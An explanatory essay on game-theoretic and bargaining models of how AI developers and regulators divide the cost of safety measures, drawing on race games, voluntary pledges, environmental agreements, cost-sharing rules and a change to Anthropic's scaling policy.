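Reaching the goal takes W rounds at a speed of 1. In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c and has a speed of 1. Unsafe play costs nothing and has a higher speed s, so a developer that always plays unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. The developers share a small benefit b in each round, with more going to the faster one. The first to finish wins a large prize B, and developers that tie split it. A developer that always plays unsafe suffers a disaster that wipes out its earnings with probability p_r, and one that plays unsafe half the time has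 half that risk.

The model simulates a population of developers. Each tends to copy others that earn more, rather than working out the best strategy, and occasionally changes strategy at random. The model then calculates the share of time that each strategy prevails in the long run.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe developers earn an average of B/2W each per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but may lose everything, so they average (1 − p_r)sB/2W. The safe pair does better when

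p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This does not mean that safe play will spread. An unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize and averages (1 − p_r)sB/W, while the safe one earns almost nothing. Imitation favours safe play only if it earns more against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below a 33% risk, developers play unsafe and are collectively better off for it. Above 78%, they play safe without any rule. Between the two, they would all earn more if everyone played safe, but they play unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race regulation is necessary only in this middle zone, and that it does harm when the risk is lower.

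In the middle zone, developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues set c to 1, b to 4, W to 100 and B to 10,000. With these values, a 60% disaster risk and no monitoring, two safe developers earn about 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each. If only one is safe, it earns less than 1 and its unsafe rival earns about 61. A developer that promised to play safe whatever its rival did would therefore end up with almost nothing, because the rival would earn more by playing unsafe.

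The conclusion about low risks depends on the model's measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers and leaves out the public. If each disaster also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, safe play would be better for everyone together at any risk above 17%, instead of 33%. The developers' behaviour would stay the same, so the zone that needs regulation would be much larger.

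### Pledges with sanctions

A blanket penalty on unsafe play requires the regulator to know which zone a race is in, and early in a technology's life it usually doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds voluntary pledges to the race game. Before racing, two developers can agree to play safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. Joining lowers a developer's payoff in every round because it means giving up other options. A developer that joins and then plays unsafe faces a sanction that slows it down, while one that refuses can play unsafe without penalty.

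The sanction comes either from the other developer, which loses some speed of its own by punishing, or from an institution outside the race, such as the European Union. The version with punishment by the other developer has five strategies:

| Strategy | Joins the pledge? | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | No | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe |
| Independent safe player | No | Safe |
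| Passive pledger | Yes | Safe if the other joins, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other joins, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |

Open risk-takers prevail when the risk is low, enforcers in the lower part of the middle zone, and independent safe players at higher risks. In each case, developers mostly do what is best for them as a group.

Pledges work here because enforcers are safe only with partners that have also pledged. At a risk of 60%, two enforcers earn about 51 each, minus the cost of the pledge. When an open risk-taker meets an enforcer, both are unsafe and the risk-taker earns 31, compared with 61 against an unconditionally safe developer. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers earn about 62 each, so developers do better by refusing the pledge, and nobody punishes them for it.

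Cheats are a problem when punishing them slows the enforcer a lot. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, the sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer stays ahead. In another, the enforcer loses as much speed as the cheat and comes to a standstill, and cheats then survive in the population.

Pledges outperform blanket sanctions in two situations. If sanctions hurt the target a lot and the punisher little, applying them to everyone suppresses unsafe play across much of the low-risk zone, where unsafe play benefits the developers. Less efficient sanctions, applied to everyone, leave a lot of unsafe play in the middle zone, and pledges reduce it. The results are similar when an institution imposes the sanctions. A regulator that knew the risk could aim its sanctions at the middle zone, and would then need pledges less.

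The result assumes that a pledged developer always discovers its partner's cheating and that the sanction can follow at once, but in reality a company could hide a skipped test for months. The pledge also relies on the threat that a developer will play unsafe if its rival refuses to join, which is a poor threat if the public suffers most of the harm. As in the original race game, a low-risk race counts as a success even if outsiders would have preferred more caution.

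The model offers little guidance on how a developer and a regulator should divide the cost of safety. The developers pay for acting safely and for making the pledge, and also for enforcement if they punish one another. If an institution punishes them instead, the public presumably pays for enforcement, but Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs for future work.

### Commitments with compensation

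A prior agreement can also settle who takes the less attractive role. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) considers two firms that choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology for the same market. If both choose the same one, each gets only part of the benefit, so they may do better by choosing differently, although each would prefer to have the high-benefit technology itself. The firms can arrange a commitment before they choose. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) studies such commitments together with institutional incentives, and includes a cost of arranging the commitments.

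The dispute over a safety measure has a similar structure, and compensation can make the worse role acceptable. In the running example, the developer could commit to taking the measure at a cost of 6, and the regulator could commit to paying the developer 3 in return. The developer would then get 5 and the regulator 9, compared with 3.2 and 8 if each side guessed what the other would do. Both gain as long as arranging the deal costs the developer less than 1.8 and the regulator less than 1. But a regulator that expects to commit first can hope for 12 and has no reason to accept 9.

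### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised to bear a large cost under its Responsible Scaling Policy and later withdrew the promise. The original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to any case where another developer was reaching the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. GovAI adds that many people still believed the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

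Anthropic's main reason for the change is the collective action problem of pausing alone while rivals continue. It also says it had hoped evidence of dangerous capabilities in a model would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were often ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth.

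According to GovAI, the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Commitments generally have this weakness when they depend on a fact that the committed side itself reports.

The new policy ties its most demanding promises to what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Version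 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

This resembles the enforcer's strategy in the pledge model, which is to be safe only with others that are safe. It also fits the result that unconditional safety does badly against an unsafe rival. But pledges in the model depend on an agreement between developers, reliable detection and a sanction. Anthropic's policy has no counterparty, and the company warns that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The episode shows how little holds a developer to a pledge without sanctions, but it doesn't test whether pledges with sanctions would work.

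GovAI argues that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. It also says that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and that other companies may now weaken their own promises. Finally, it argues that if the real obstacle is the difficulty of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

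On balance, though, GovAI was fairly favourable. It had already thought a pause unlikely, and it prefers honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. It also notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the earlier promise was worth less than many people had assumed.

The change can also affect what a government expects to pay. In the game of chicken, a developer that commits to paying no matter what gives the regulator no reason to contribute. Anthropic puts some pressure on governments to act by saying that it cannot meet the most demanding standards alone. But it has not committed to refusing to pay. Anthropic states in a later update that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, so a government could still hope that the company will bear the cost alone.

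GovAI suggests some promises that would have cost Anthropic relatively little, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Outsiders could check these more easily than a judgment about whether risk is acceptable, and Anthropic would have less of an excuse to abandon them because of what a rival does.

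## How would a negotiated agreement divide the cost?

In the running example, the safety measure costs 6 and is worth 8 to the developer and 12 to the regulator. An agreement reached today would give them the full joint gain of 14, compared with an expected joint gain of 8 if each waits for the other to pay. Any division of the cost would leave both better off than having no measure, because each values it at more than 6. Bargaining theory is an attempt to predict which division they will choose.

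### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard answer in 1950. He set out four conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, rather than modeling the talks themselves. The two sides should not pass up an agreement that would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Sides in identical positions should get the same. The units in which a side measures its payoff should not affect the agreement. Removing an option that the two sides would not have chosen should not change their choice. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

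The developer pays x and the regulator pays 6 − x. Suppose nobody takes the measure if talks fail, so both sides then get 0. If they agree, the developer gains 8 − x and the regulator gains 12 − (6 − x), or 6 + x. The product (8 − x)(6 + x) is largest when the two gains are equal, which happens at x = 1. The developer then pays 1, the regulator pays 5, and each gains 7.

The regulator pays more because it has more to gain. When bargaining power is equal and failed talks leave both sides with nothing, Nash's rule reduces to

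x = c/2 + (b_D − b_R)/2.

The two sides start from an even split of 3 each, and the side with the larger benefit then takes on another 2, which is half the difference between their benefits. Under an even split, the regulator would lose 9 if talks broke down and the developer only 5, so the developer can press for better terms.

Liability can reverse this result. If courts made the developer compensate victims for some of the harm, the measure might be worth 12 to the developer and 8 to the regulator. The developer would then pay 5 and the regulator 1.

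The same formula also applies to measures that neither side would take alone. If such a measure costs 15, the developer pays 5.5 and the regulator 9.5, and each gains 2.5. Because this case is a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement has to be binding.

Nash's second condition gives the two sides equal bargaining power. A generalized version drops that condition and lets the developer take a share α of the joint gain from agreement. If d_D and d_R are the two sides' payoffs when talks fail, the developer pays

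x = b_D − d_D − α(b_D + b_R − c − d_D − d_R).

With a quarter of the bargaining power and no threat, the developer pays 4.5. With three-quarters, the formula gives −2.5, so the regulator covers the whole cost and pays the developer 2.5 as well.

### What happens if the talks fail

Now suppose that if talks fail, the legislature imposes a mandate with probability one half. The mandate costs the developer 8 instead of 6, because it prescribes methods poorly suited to the developer's systems. Under the mandate, the developer gets 8 minus 8, or 0, and the regulator gets 12. If the legislature does nothing, both get 0. The disagreement point is therefore 0 for the developer and an expected 6 for the regulator.

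An agreement still produces 14, but only 8 of this is a gain over the disagreement point. With equal bargaining power, each side takes 4 of the gain. The developer ends up with 4, so it pays 4, and the regulator ends up with 10, so it pays 2.

In this model, the legislature never imposes the mandate, because the two sides always agree first. The threat of a mandate still moves 3 of the cost from the regulator to the developer, because each side judges an offer by what it would get if it refused. The regulator can now expect 6 from refusing instead of nothing, so it rejects terms it would previously have accepted.

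The developer's payment rises by 0.6 for each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a mandate, and reaches the whole cost of 6 at 83%. Above that, the developer would agree to more than 6, perhaps by doing additional safety work, because the mandate would cost it 8.

A strong threat of a mandate also makes bargaining power less important. Without a threat, the developer's payment differs by 7 depending on whether it has a quarter or three-quarters of the bargaining power. With a 50% chance of a mandate, the difference is 4. If the mandate is certain, the difference is only 1, because the two sides then divide only the 2 they save by avoiding the mandate's extra cost.

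A mandate is only one possible result of failed talks. The table shows the agreed payments for several possible results, assuming equal bargaining power.

| If talks fail | Developer's and regulator's payoffs without a deal | Developer pays in the deal | Regulator pays in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever takes the measure | 0 and 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Both hold out in a war of attrition | 2 and 6 | 3 | 3 |
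| The legislature imposes a mandate costing 8 with 50% probability | 0 and 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The legislature is certain to impose a mandate costing 6 | 2 and 12 | 6 | 0 |
| The regulator pays for the measure alone | 8 and 6 | 0 | 6 |

If failed talks lead to the war of attrition with constant concession rates, the two sides split the cost evenly, however much each benefits from the measure. Without an agreement, each side can expect only what it would get by paying the full cost alone. An agreement therefore leaves them better off by a combined amount equal to the cost of the measure, and each takes half of that gain.

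The regulator gets its worst deal when everyone knows it would go ahead alone. A public laboratory that is ready to run the tests can therefore weaken the regulator's bargaining position, unless the law lets it charge the developer.

### Offers, counter-offers and impatience

Nash's rule takes bargaining power as given, whereas Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model derives it from how the two sides negotiate. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) describes the set-up as two people dividing a cake. One proposes a division, and if the other accepts, the game ends. If not, they swap roles in the next round, and this can go on forever.

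A side's discount factor is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one round later, so a more impatient side has a lower discount factor. Suppose the developer's is 0.8 and the regulator's is 0.95. Each round of delay then reduces the value of the developer's payoff by a fifth and the regulator's by a twentieth. The two sides are dividing the joint gain of 14, and neither gets anything until they agree. The developer makes the first offer.

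Let D be the developer's payoff when it is the one proposing, and R the regulator's payoff when the regulator proposes. A regulator that rejects an offer can get R one round later, which is worth 0.95R now. The developer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so

D = 14 − 0.95R.

By the same reasoning, a regulator that proposes has to offer the developer 0.8D, so

R = 14 − 0.8D.

Together the two equations give D = 0.7/0.24, or about 2.9. The developer's benefit is 8, so it pays 8 − 2.9, or about 5.1, of the cost of 6. The regulator accepts the first offer and pays the remaining 0.9.

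Most of this result comes from the developer's impatience. If its discount factor were also 0.95, it would pay only 0.8. Who makes the first offer matters much less, since the developer would pay 5.7 if the regulator went first. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the outcome approaches the generalized Nash solution, with the more patient side having more bargaining power. In this example, the developer's share of the bargaining power approaches 19%, and its payment approaches 5.4.

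Which side is impatient depends largely on what the developer may do during the talks. Delay is expensive for a developer that cannot release its model until the talks end, but it costs the developer little if the model is already on sale, and the public then remains exposed to the risk. *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999) examines what each side gets while the talks continue, called its inside option, along with discount rates, the risk of breakdown and outside options, which are what a side can get by walking away. A rule on whether sales may continue during a dispute could affect how the cost is divided more than the negotiators' arguments do.

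In a model of offers and counter-offers, the effect of a legislative threat also depends on who controls it. Suppose the two sides are equally patient and make their offers in quick succession. If they hurry because they fear the legislature may end the talks at any moment, the outcome matches Nash's and the developer pays 4. But suppose only the regulator can end the talks, by asking the legislature for a mandate that has a 50% chance of passing. Walking away is then worth 6 to the regulator. It would get 7 from an agreement even without the threat, so it has no reason to leave, and the developer pays 1, as it would without the threat. The regulator's option affects the agreement only if the mandate's chance of passing exceeds 58%. At 75%, leaving is worth 9 to the regulator, so the developer has to pay 3 to keep it from walking away.

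Two other models cast doubt on precise figures like 5.1. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the two sides play a game during each period of disagreement, and the bargaining can have several outcomes instead of Rubinstein's single one. This applies to a developer and a regulator if either can take the safety measure alone while they negotiate. In a model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. A side with a larger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two sides towards an even split of the gain.

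### Agreements between regulators and polluters

The published models closest to a bargain over AI safety come from environmental economics. In a voluntary agreement, a firm or an industry promises to pollute less, and the government usually refrains from passing a law in return. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model such agreements under the threat of legislation. They find that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally leads to a larger reduction in pollution. If the probability is high enough, the reduction can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

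In a variant of the running example, the regulator has no money, the developer gains nothing from safety itself, and the two negotiate over how much safety work the developer will do. The full programme costs 6 under an agreement and 8 under a mandate, and half the spending buys half the safety. If the talks fail, there is a 50% chance of a mandate, so the developer expects to lose 4 and will agree to spend up to that amount. The regulator expects half of the full safety if the talks fail. The same safety would cost 3 under an agreement, so the regulator insists on at least 3. Both would therefore accept any amount from 3 to 4.

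At a 75% chance of a mandate, the range is 4.5 to 6, which includes the full programme. But a developer with most of the bargaining power would still spend only about 4.5. At lower probabilities, the two sides never agree on the full programme.

In a companion article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli conclude that whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment depends on the size of the threat, the allocation of bargaining power, and the social cost of public funds. Public funds have a social cost because taxes discourage some work and investment, so government spending of 1 may cost society 1.3. At that rate, the regulator's benefit of 12 in the running example would justify only 9.2 of public spending. With equal bargaining power, the developer's payment would rise from 1 to 2.4 without a threat, and from 4 to 4.7 with a 50% chance of a mandate.

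The probability of a law depends partly on what firms do. *The Impact of Voluntary Environmental Agreements on Firms’ Incentives for Technology Adoption* (Lehmann, 2000) models a regulator and an industry representative who exchange offers over which policy to use and how strict it should be. Planned regulation can also be contested politically in this model. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* derives the probability of a law from a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In the running example, lobbying that cut the chance of a mandate from 50% to 25% would lower the developer's payment from 4 to 2.5. The developer would therefore spend up to 1.5 on lobbying against the bill, even though the legislature would never vote on it.

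Economists disagree about whether the public gains from these agreements. In the model with two lobbies, the regulator and the polluters always reach an agreement that raises welfare and is more efficient than the pollution limit that serves as the threat. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) finds that some agreements could raise firms' costs and lower social welfare. Hansen's warning seems the safer guide for policy, since an agreement only has to benefit the parties that sign it.

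Schmelzer's *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy* (1997) finds that a voluntary agreement can reach the efficient level of emissions if there is only one technology for reducing pollution. If the two sides can choose any level, they settle on emissions above the efficient one, both under Nash bargaining and when one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A government that wants a particular test from AI developers may therefore do better to fix the test first and negotiate only over who pays for it.

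### How governments have paid their share

The state often contributes something other than a direct payment to these agreements, such as a tax rebate or a promise to limit further regulation. Barth, Brau and colleagues, in *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, describe a Danish scheme that attracted energy-intensive companies mainly through a large rebate on the carbon dioxide tax. Around 150 industrial companies and 100 greenhouses had joined by 1998. In a Dutch covenant of 1999, energy-intensive industries promised to match the world's best energy efficiency at as many of their plants as possible by 2012. The state promised to take no further specific measures on energy saving or carbon dioxide, but kept the right to levy general energy taxes.

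In terms of the model, the Dutch government's contribution was to give up its threat. This costs the treasury little, but it leaves the government with less to bargain with if the industry falls short. Germany's packaging rules dealt with this problem in advance. Producers had a legal duty to take back and recycle their own packaging, but those that paid fees to a collective recycling system were exempt. If the system stopped working or the fees went unpaid, the individual duty came back into force automatically. Such a threat is more believable than most, because nobody has to pass a new law to carry it out.

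Barth and colleagues consider a regulatory threat crucial for ambitious targets. They also note that most of the European agreements outside the Netherlands were not legally binding, and that there was too little evidence at the time to say how well such agreements worked.

### When several firms negotiate together

When several firms are involved, each hopes that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Barth and colleagues suggest ways to limit it, such as reserving most of the benefits for firms that sign, requiring a minimum number of signatories, and setting a minimum contribution. They add that agreements are easier to reach in industries with few firms, but can reduce competition by encouraging tacit collusion or keeping new firms out.

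In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2002) study how a regulator and several firms divide the gains from an agreement. They find that the firm most aggressively opposed to environmental control essentially determines the outcome, which they call the "toughest firm principle".

Suppose a common standard needs the consent of three AI developers, who would accept costs of up to 5, 4 and 2. The standard cannot cost any of them more than 2, although two would accept more. The regulator might do better by signing separate agreements, or by threatening a mandate only for firms that refuse to join, as under the German packaging rules. If the firms are rivals, however, separate agreements would leave the most willing developer with a cost that its competitors escape.

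### Which results apply to AI

The reasoning behind the legislative threat should also apply to AI. It requires only that a developer expects a law to be worse for it than the agreement, and that the regulator prefers the agreement to waiting for an uncertain law. The argument for flexibility also seems to apply, since a developer is likely to know cheaper ways of making its own model safe than a legislature could prescribe. Free-riding should be easier to control because few companies build the most advanced models.

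Most environmental agreements set targets that outsiders can measure. Germany's aluminium producers promised in 1997 to cut their emissions of two greenhouse gases to half their 1990 level by 2005. French carmakers and their suppliers agreed to recover 85% of the weight of scrapped vehicles by 2002. The risk from an AI model is much harder to measure, so an agreement on AI safety would have to specify tests, staff or spending instead.

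The threat of legislation is also vaguer for AI than in the environmental models. In those models, both sides know what the law would require if talks failed, and disagree at most about how likely it is to pass. An AI developer may have little idea what a legislature would require or what compliance would cost. If the two sides expect different outcomes from failed talks, they can reject a deal that would have suited both. The simple models also assume that each side knows the other's costs and benefits, and that the developer cannot avoid the mandate by moving elsewhere.

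The length of an agreement also matters more for AI. The Dutch government promised not to impose new energy-saving measures under a covenant with a target date 13 years away. The same promise to an AI developer would be a far larger concession, because the government would give up its powers over models whose capabilities nobody can foresee. An agreement on AI could limit the concession by covering a single model or by expiring after a year or two.

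An AI developer may value safety more than a typical polluter values clean air, because an unsafe model can drive away the developer's customers and staff. In Nash's formula, the more the developer benefits from safety, the larger its share of the cost, so it has a reason to play down those benefits in the talks.

### May a regulator trade safety for money?

In many legal systems, a regulator can't accept a little less safety in return for a lower cost, although the bargaining models assume it can. Barth and colleagues explain that government agencies may not bargain away the state's ability to protect health and safety, or use an agreement to get around a statute or a court ruling. Some European directives require permits for polluting activities, and an agreement cannot replace the permit. European law mostly places dangerous activities under strict rules of this kind, so the limits on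 agreements could be tightest for the most dangerous AI systems.

There are good reasons for these limits. Private negotiations exclude the people the harm would affect. Barth and colleagues warn that firms can win officials over with the prospect of a later job, and that agencies with shrinking budgets may accept a weak target because an agreement is quicker than a formal rule.

Regulators routinely bargain with the firms they oversee. The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation* (2026) argues that such agreements are the core of regulation, with examples from climate policy, public health, gun control and AI. The bargaining models therefore describe a real practice, but a particular bargain may still be unlawful or unwise.

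A better reply is that the legal limits mainly protect the level of safety, not the division of its cost. In the running example, the measure is fixed and the two sides negotiate only over who pays the 6. A regulator can agree to pay part of it without giving up any safety, if it has the authority to spend the money. Even then, European state aid rules generally forbid paying firms in ways that distort competition, with an exception when the environmental benefit outweighs the harm. The level of safety is also never fully separate from who pays, because a developer that pays for a test has a reason to choose the cheapest version.

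Legislatures can also authorize an agency in advance to conclude such a bargain, or they can block one. In Flanders, the parliament has 45 days to veto an environmental covenant. A veto can strengthen the regulator's bargaining position, just as Schelling's union leaders gained from their members' demands. If the legislature would reject any deal in which the public pays more than 2, the developer in the running example has to pay at least 4. The developer would agree to pay 4, since the resulting payoff of 4 is better than nothing. But if the measure were worth only 3 to the developer, the same veto would prevent an agreement that both sides wanted.

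## What changes when the cost is shared?

Even when a developer and a regulator would both gain from a safety measure, they can lose years disputing who pays for it. A sharing rule, which fixes each side's part of the cost in advance, removes much of the reason to wait. Suppose the law requires the side that gives in to pay a fraction f of the cost and the other side to pay the rest. In the waiting contest described earlier, f is 1.

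### How a sharing rule shortens the wait

Under the rule, a developer that gives in gets b_D − fc. If the regulator gives in first, the developer pays only (1 − f)c, which saves it (2f − 1)c. Waiting costs the developer r(b_D − fc) at an annual rate. As before, the developer is indifferent when the expected saving equals the cost of delay, which requires

regulator's concession rate = r(b_D − fc) / ((2f − 1)c).

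The developer's rate has the same form, with b_R in place of b_D.

If f is two thirds, the side that gives in pays 4 in the running example and the other side pays 2. The regulator then gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 4/2, or 0.2 a year, and the developer at a rate of 0.1 × 8/2, or 0.4 a year. The expected delay falls from 7.5 years to 1/0.6, or about 1.7 years, because giving in now costs less, so each year of delay postpones a larger gain, and because the saving from waiting has shrunk from 6 to 2.

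| Share paid by the side that gives in | It pays | The other side pays | Expected delay | Expected joint loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 7.5 years | 6 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 years | 3.6 |
| 67% | 4 | 2 | 1.7 years | 2 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 11 months | 1.2 |
| 51% | 3.06 | 2.94 | 1 month | 0.12 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | None | 0 |

As the split nears one half, the saving from waiting disappears while the cost of waiting remains, so the concession rates grow without limit. At exactly one half, both sides pay immediately. The factor 2f − 1 also appears in Alesina and Drazen's model, but they treat the unequal split as a sign of how polarized a society is, not as something a government can choose.

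A contribution toward the cost shortens the wait more when it comes from the side that held out than when it comes from an outside funder. If a foundation paid 2 of the 6 for whichever side gave in, that side would pay 4, as it does under the sharing rule, but the side that held out would pay nothing. The expected delay would be 3.3 years, twice as long as under that rule.

All these figures assume the equilibrium with constant concession rates. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) studies who volunteers for a job that benefits a whole group. It finds that if the benefits end at some date, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost volunteers immediately, other things equal. In the running example, the regulator would therefore volunteer immediately, with or without a sharing rule. The rule would only reduce the regulator's payment from 6 to 4.

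Bilodeau and Slivinski also point out that someone who cares enough about how a job is done may take it just to keep others from doing it. A nearly even split of the cost makes this more likely. With a 55–45 split, waiting saves a side only 0.6, so a developer that values running the tests itself at more than 0.6 would rather go first.

### When to announce the rule, and when to bargain instead

*Delay in Fiscal Reform* (Katayama, 2008) summarizes a model by Casella and Eichengreen in which foreign aid lightens the burden of whichever group concedes first. Announcing the aid early can speed up reform, but announcing it late can delay reform, because the groups hold out until the money is about to arrive.

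In the running example, suppose the foundation's contribution of 2 becomes available only after a year. A developer that gives in today gets 2. If it waits for the money and then gives in, it gets 4 a year from now, worth about 3.6 today. The regulator also does better by waiting, so neither gives in during that year. A legislature that spends a year debating a subsidy may therefore stop the spending it wants to encourage, unless it promises to cover work done in the meantime.

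Deadlines can have the same effect. In one version of Alesina and Drazen's model, the government threatens to impose a very painful solution on a set date, and if both groups give in on that date, a coin toss decides which one bears the larger burden. Some groups that would have given in shortly before the deadline then wait for the coin toss.

Bargaining can be quicker than a fixed rule. Katayama lets the two groups in Alesina and Drazen's model exchange offers over the split, while each still hides its own cost of delay. Bargaining takes time because the groups hold back their offers to show toughness. On average, it is still quicker if the groups are patient enough or if the fixed shares are very unequal. If the groups are very impatient, the fixed rule may be quicker. A rule that put 90% of the cost on the side that gave in might therefore take longer than having no rule, but a nearly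 even split has a good chance of saving time.

### Why committing first gains less

The rule also reduces the reward for committing first. When the side that gave in paid everything, each side was better off by 6 if it committed before the other. With f at two thirds, a developer that commits to holding out still pays 2 once the regulator gives in, so it gets 6. If the regulator commits first, the developer pays 4 and gets 4. The difference is now 2, and an even split would remove it.

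The two sides also reach an impasse less often because they have less to gain. In the earlier game, where both sides decide at the same time whether to commit, nobody takes the measure in 32% of cases. Under the two-thirds rule, this falls to about 4%. The developer commits with 12% probability and the regulator with 23%, so both commit in about 3% of cases. In another 1.5%, neither commits but both still hold out.

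But the rule has to bind the side that holds out. If nobody can force a committed developer to pay its third, the two sides are back in the original game. The regulator's promise to pay its share also has to be credible, which probably requires the legislature to set the money aside beforehand. If the two sides could renegotiate the split in each dispute, each would again gain by committing first, this time to a demand for better terms.

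Both sides can want a cost-sharing rule before a dispute begins. In the contest with constant concession rates, each side expects to get its benefit minus fc, so both gain as the split becomes more even. A regulator that is confident it will commit first would object, because it expects to get 12 without the rule.

### Measures that only joint funding can pay for

If the measure costs 14, neither side would pay for it alone, because it is worth 8 to the developer and 12 to the regulator. It is worth 20 to them together, so both can gain by sharing the cost. The developer has to pay less than 8 to gain, and more than 2 so that the regulator pays less than 12.

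A sharing rule helps here only if the split is equal enough that one side will accept the larger share. If the side that gives in has to pay 90%, or 12.6, neither side will ever give in. At 60%, the larger share is 8.4, which is too much for the developer but not for the regulator. The regulator knows that the developer will never give in, so it pays its 60% at once and the developer pays the rest. At 55%, either side could give in, so the waiting contest returns, with an expected delay of about three years.

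Alesina and Drazen suggest that a burden too large for anyone to accept may explain the French budget crisis of the 1930s. France no longer had the high inflation of the 1920s, so the deficits may not have hurt any group enough to make it concede. The crisis was still unresolved when the Second World War began.

The highest level of protection against model theft may be such a measure, since RAND expects it to require help from national security agencies. A developer might not be able to buy that help, so some contributions would have to be in kind.

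### Paying in small steps

Two sides that want to share a cost may still fail to do so if neither can hold the other to its part. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, model partners who take turns contributing to a project, with no enforceable contract and no way to get their contributions back. These partners may fail to complete a project that is worth more than it costs.

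This can happen with the measure that costs 14. If the developer pays its half first, the remaining cost is 7, which is less than the measure is worth to either side. The regulator can then hold out in the hope that the developer will pay the other half too, so they are back in a game of chicken, with an expected delay of almost 12 years. The developer would have spent 7 to enter that contest and could expect only 1 from it. If the regulator went first, it would also spend 7 and could expect 5. Neither side wants to pay first, because it would spend more than it could expect to get back.

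Admati and Perry find that the outcome is efficient if the partners make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. A developer and a government could do this by putting their shares into an account that refunds both if the total falls short. This works better for money than for staff time, which nobody can refund. It is also awkward for a government whose legislature approves funding one year at a time.

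When neither side can get its money back, each can limit its losses by paying a little at a time and stopping if the other stops. This works best if every stage is useful by itself, as in a series of separate tests, but badly for a secure data centre that protects nothing until the last part is in place.

### Matching funds

A matching offer is a pledge that depends on the other side's payment. The regulator might promise to pay 7 if the developer pays 7, and nothing otherwise. The developer accepts because it would gain 1 by doing so. The match then sets how taxpayers and the developer split the cost.

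*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* shows more generally that if players can make their commitments depend on one another's, every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium. These outcomes include all the efficient splits, but also some in which nobody pays, so conditional offers can lead to an efficient split but don't guarantee one.

The side that sets the terms of the match still has an advantage. A regulator that makes the first offer can ask the developer to pay almost 8 of the 14, while a developer that makes the first offer can propose to pay little more than 2. If the law fixed the matching rate, neither side would have this advantage.

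### Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on an activity from its tax bill, so taxpayers bear that part of the cost. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a credit for AI safety research and tax incentives for consumers who choose secure AI products. It also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work, which would shift some of the cost from taxpayers to those developers.

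In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that such incentives are more realistic than mandates in the United States because they impose no compliance costs on American companies. A credit for buyers could also influence foreign developers. Arbel gives the example of a business choosing between two AI services, one of which carries a 10% credit because it has passed a safety certification. Foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances and cars to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives, and Arbel expects AI companies to respond similarly.

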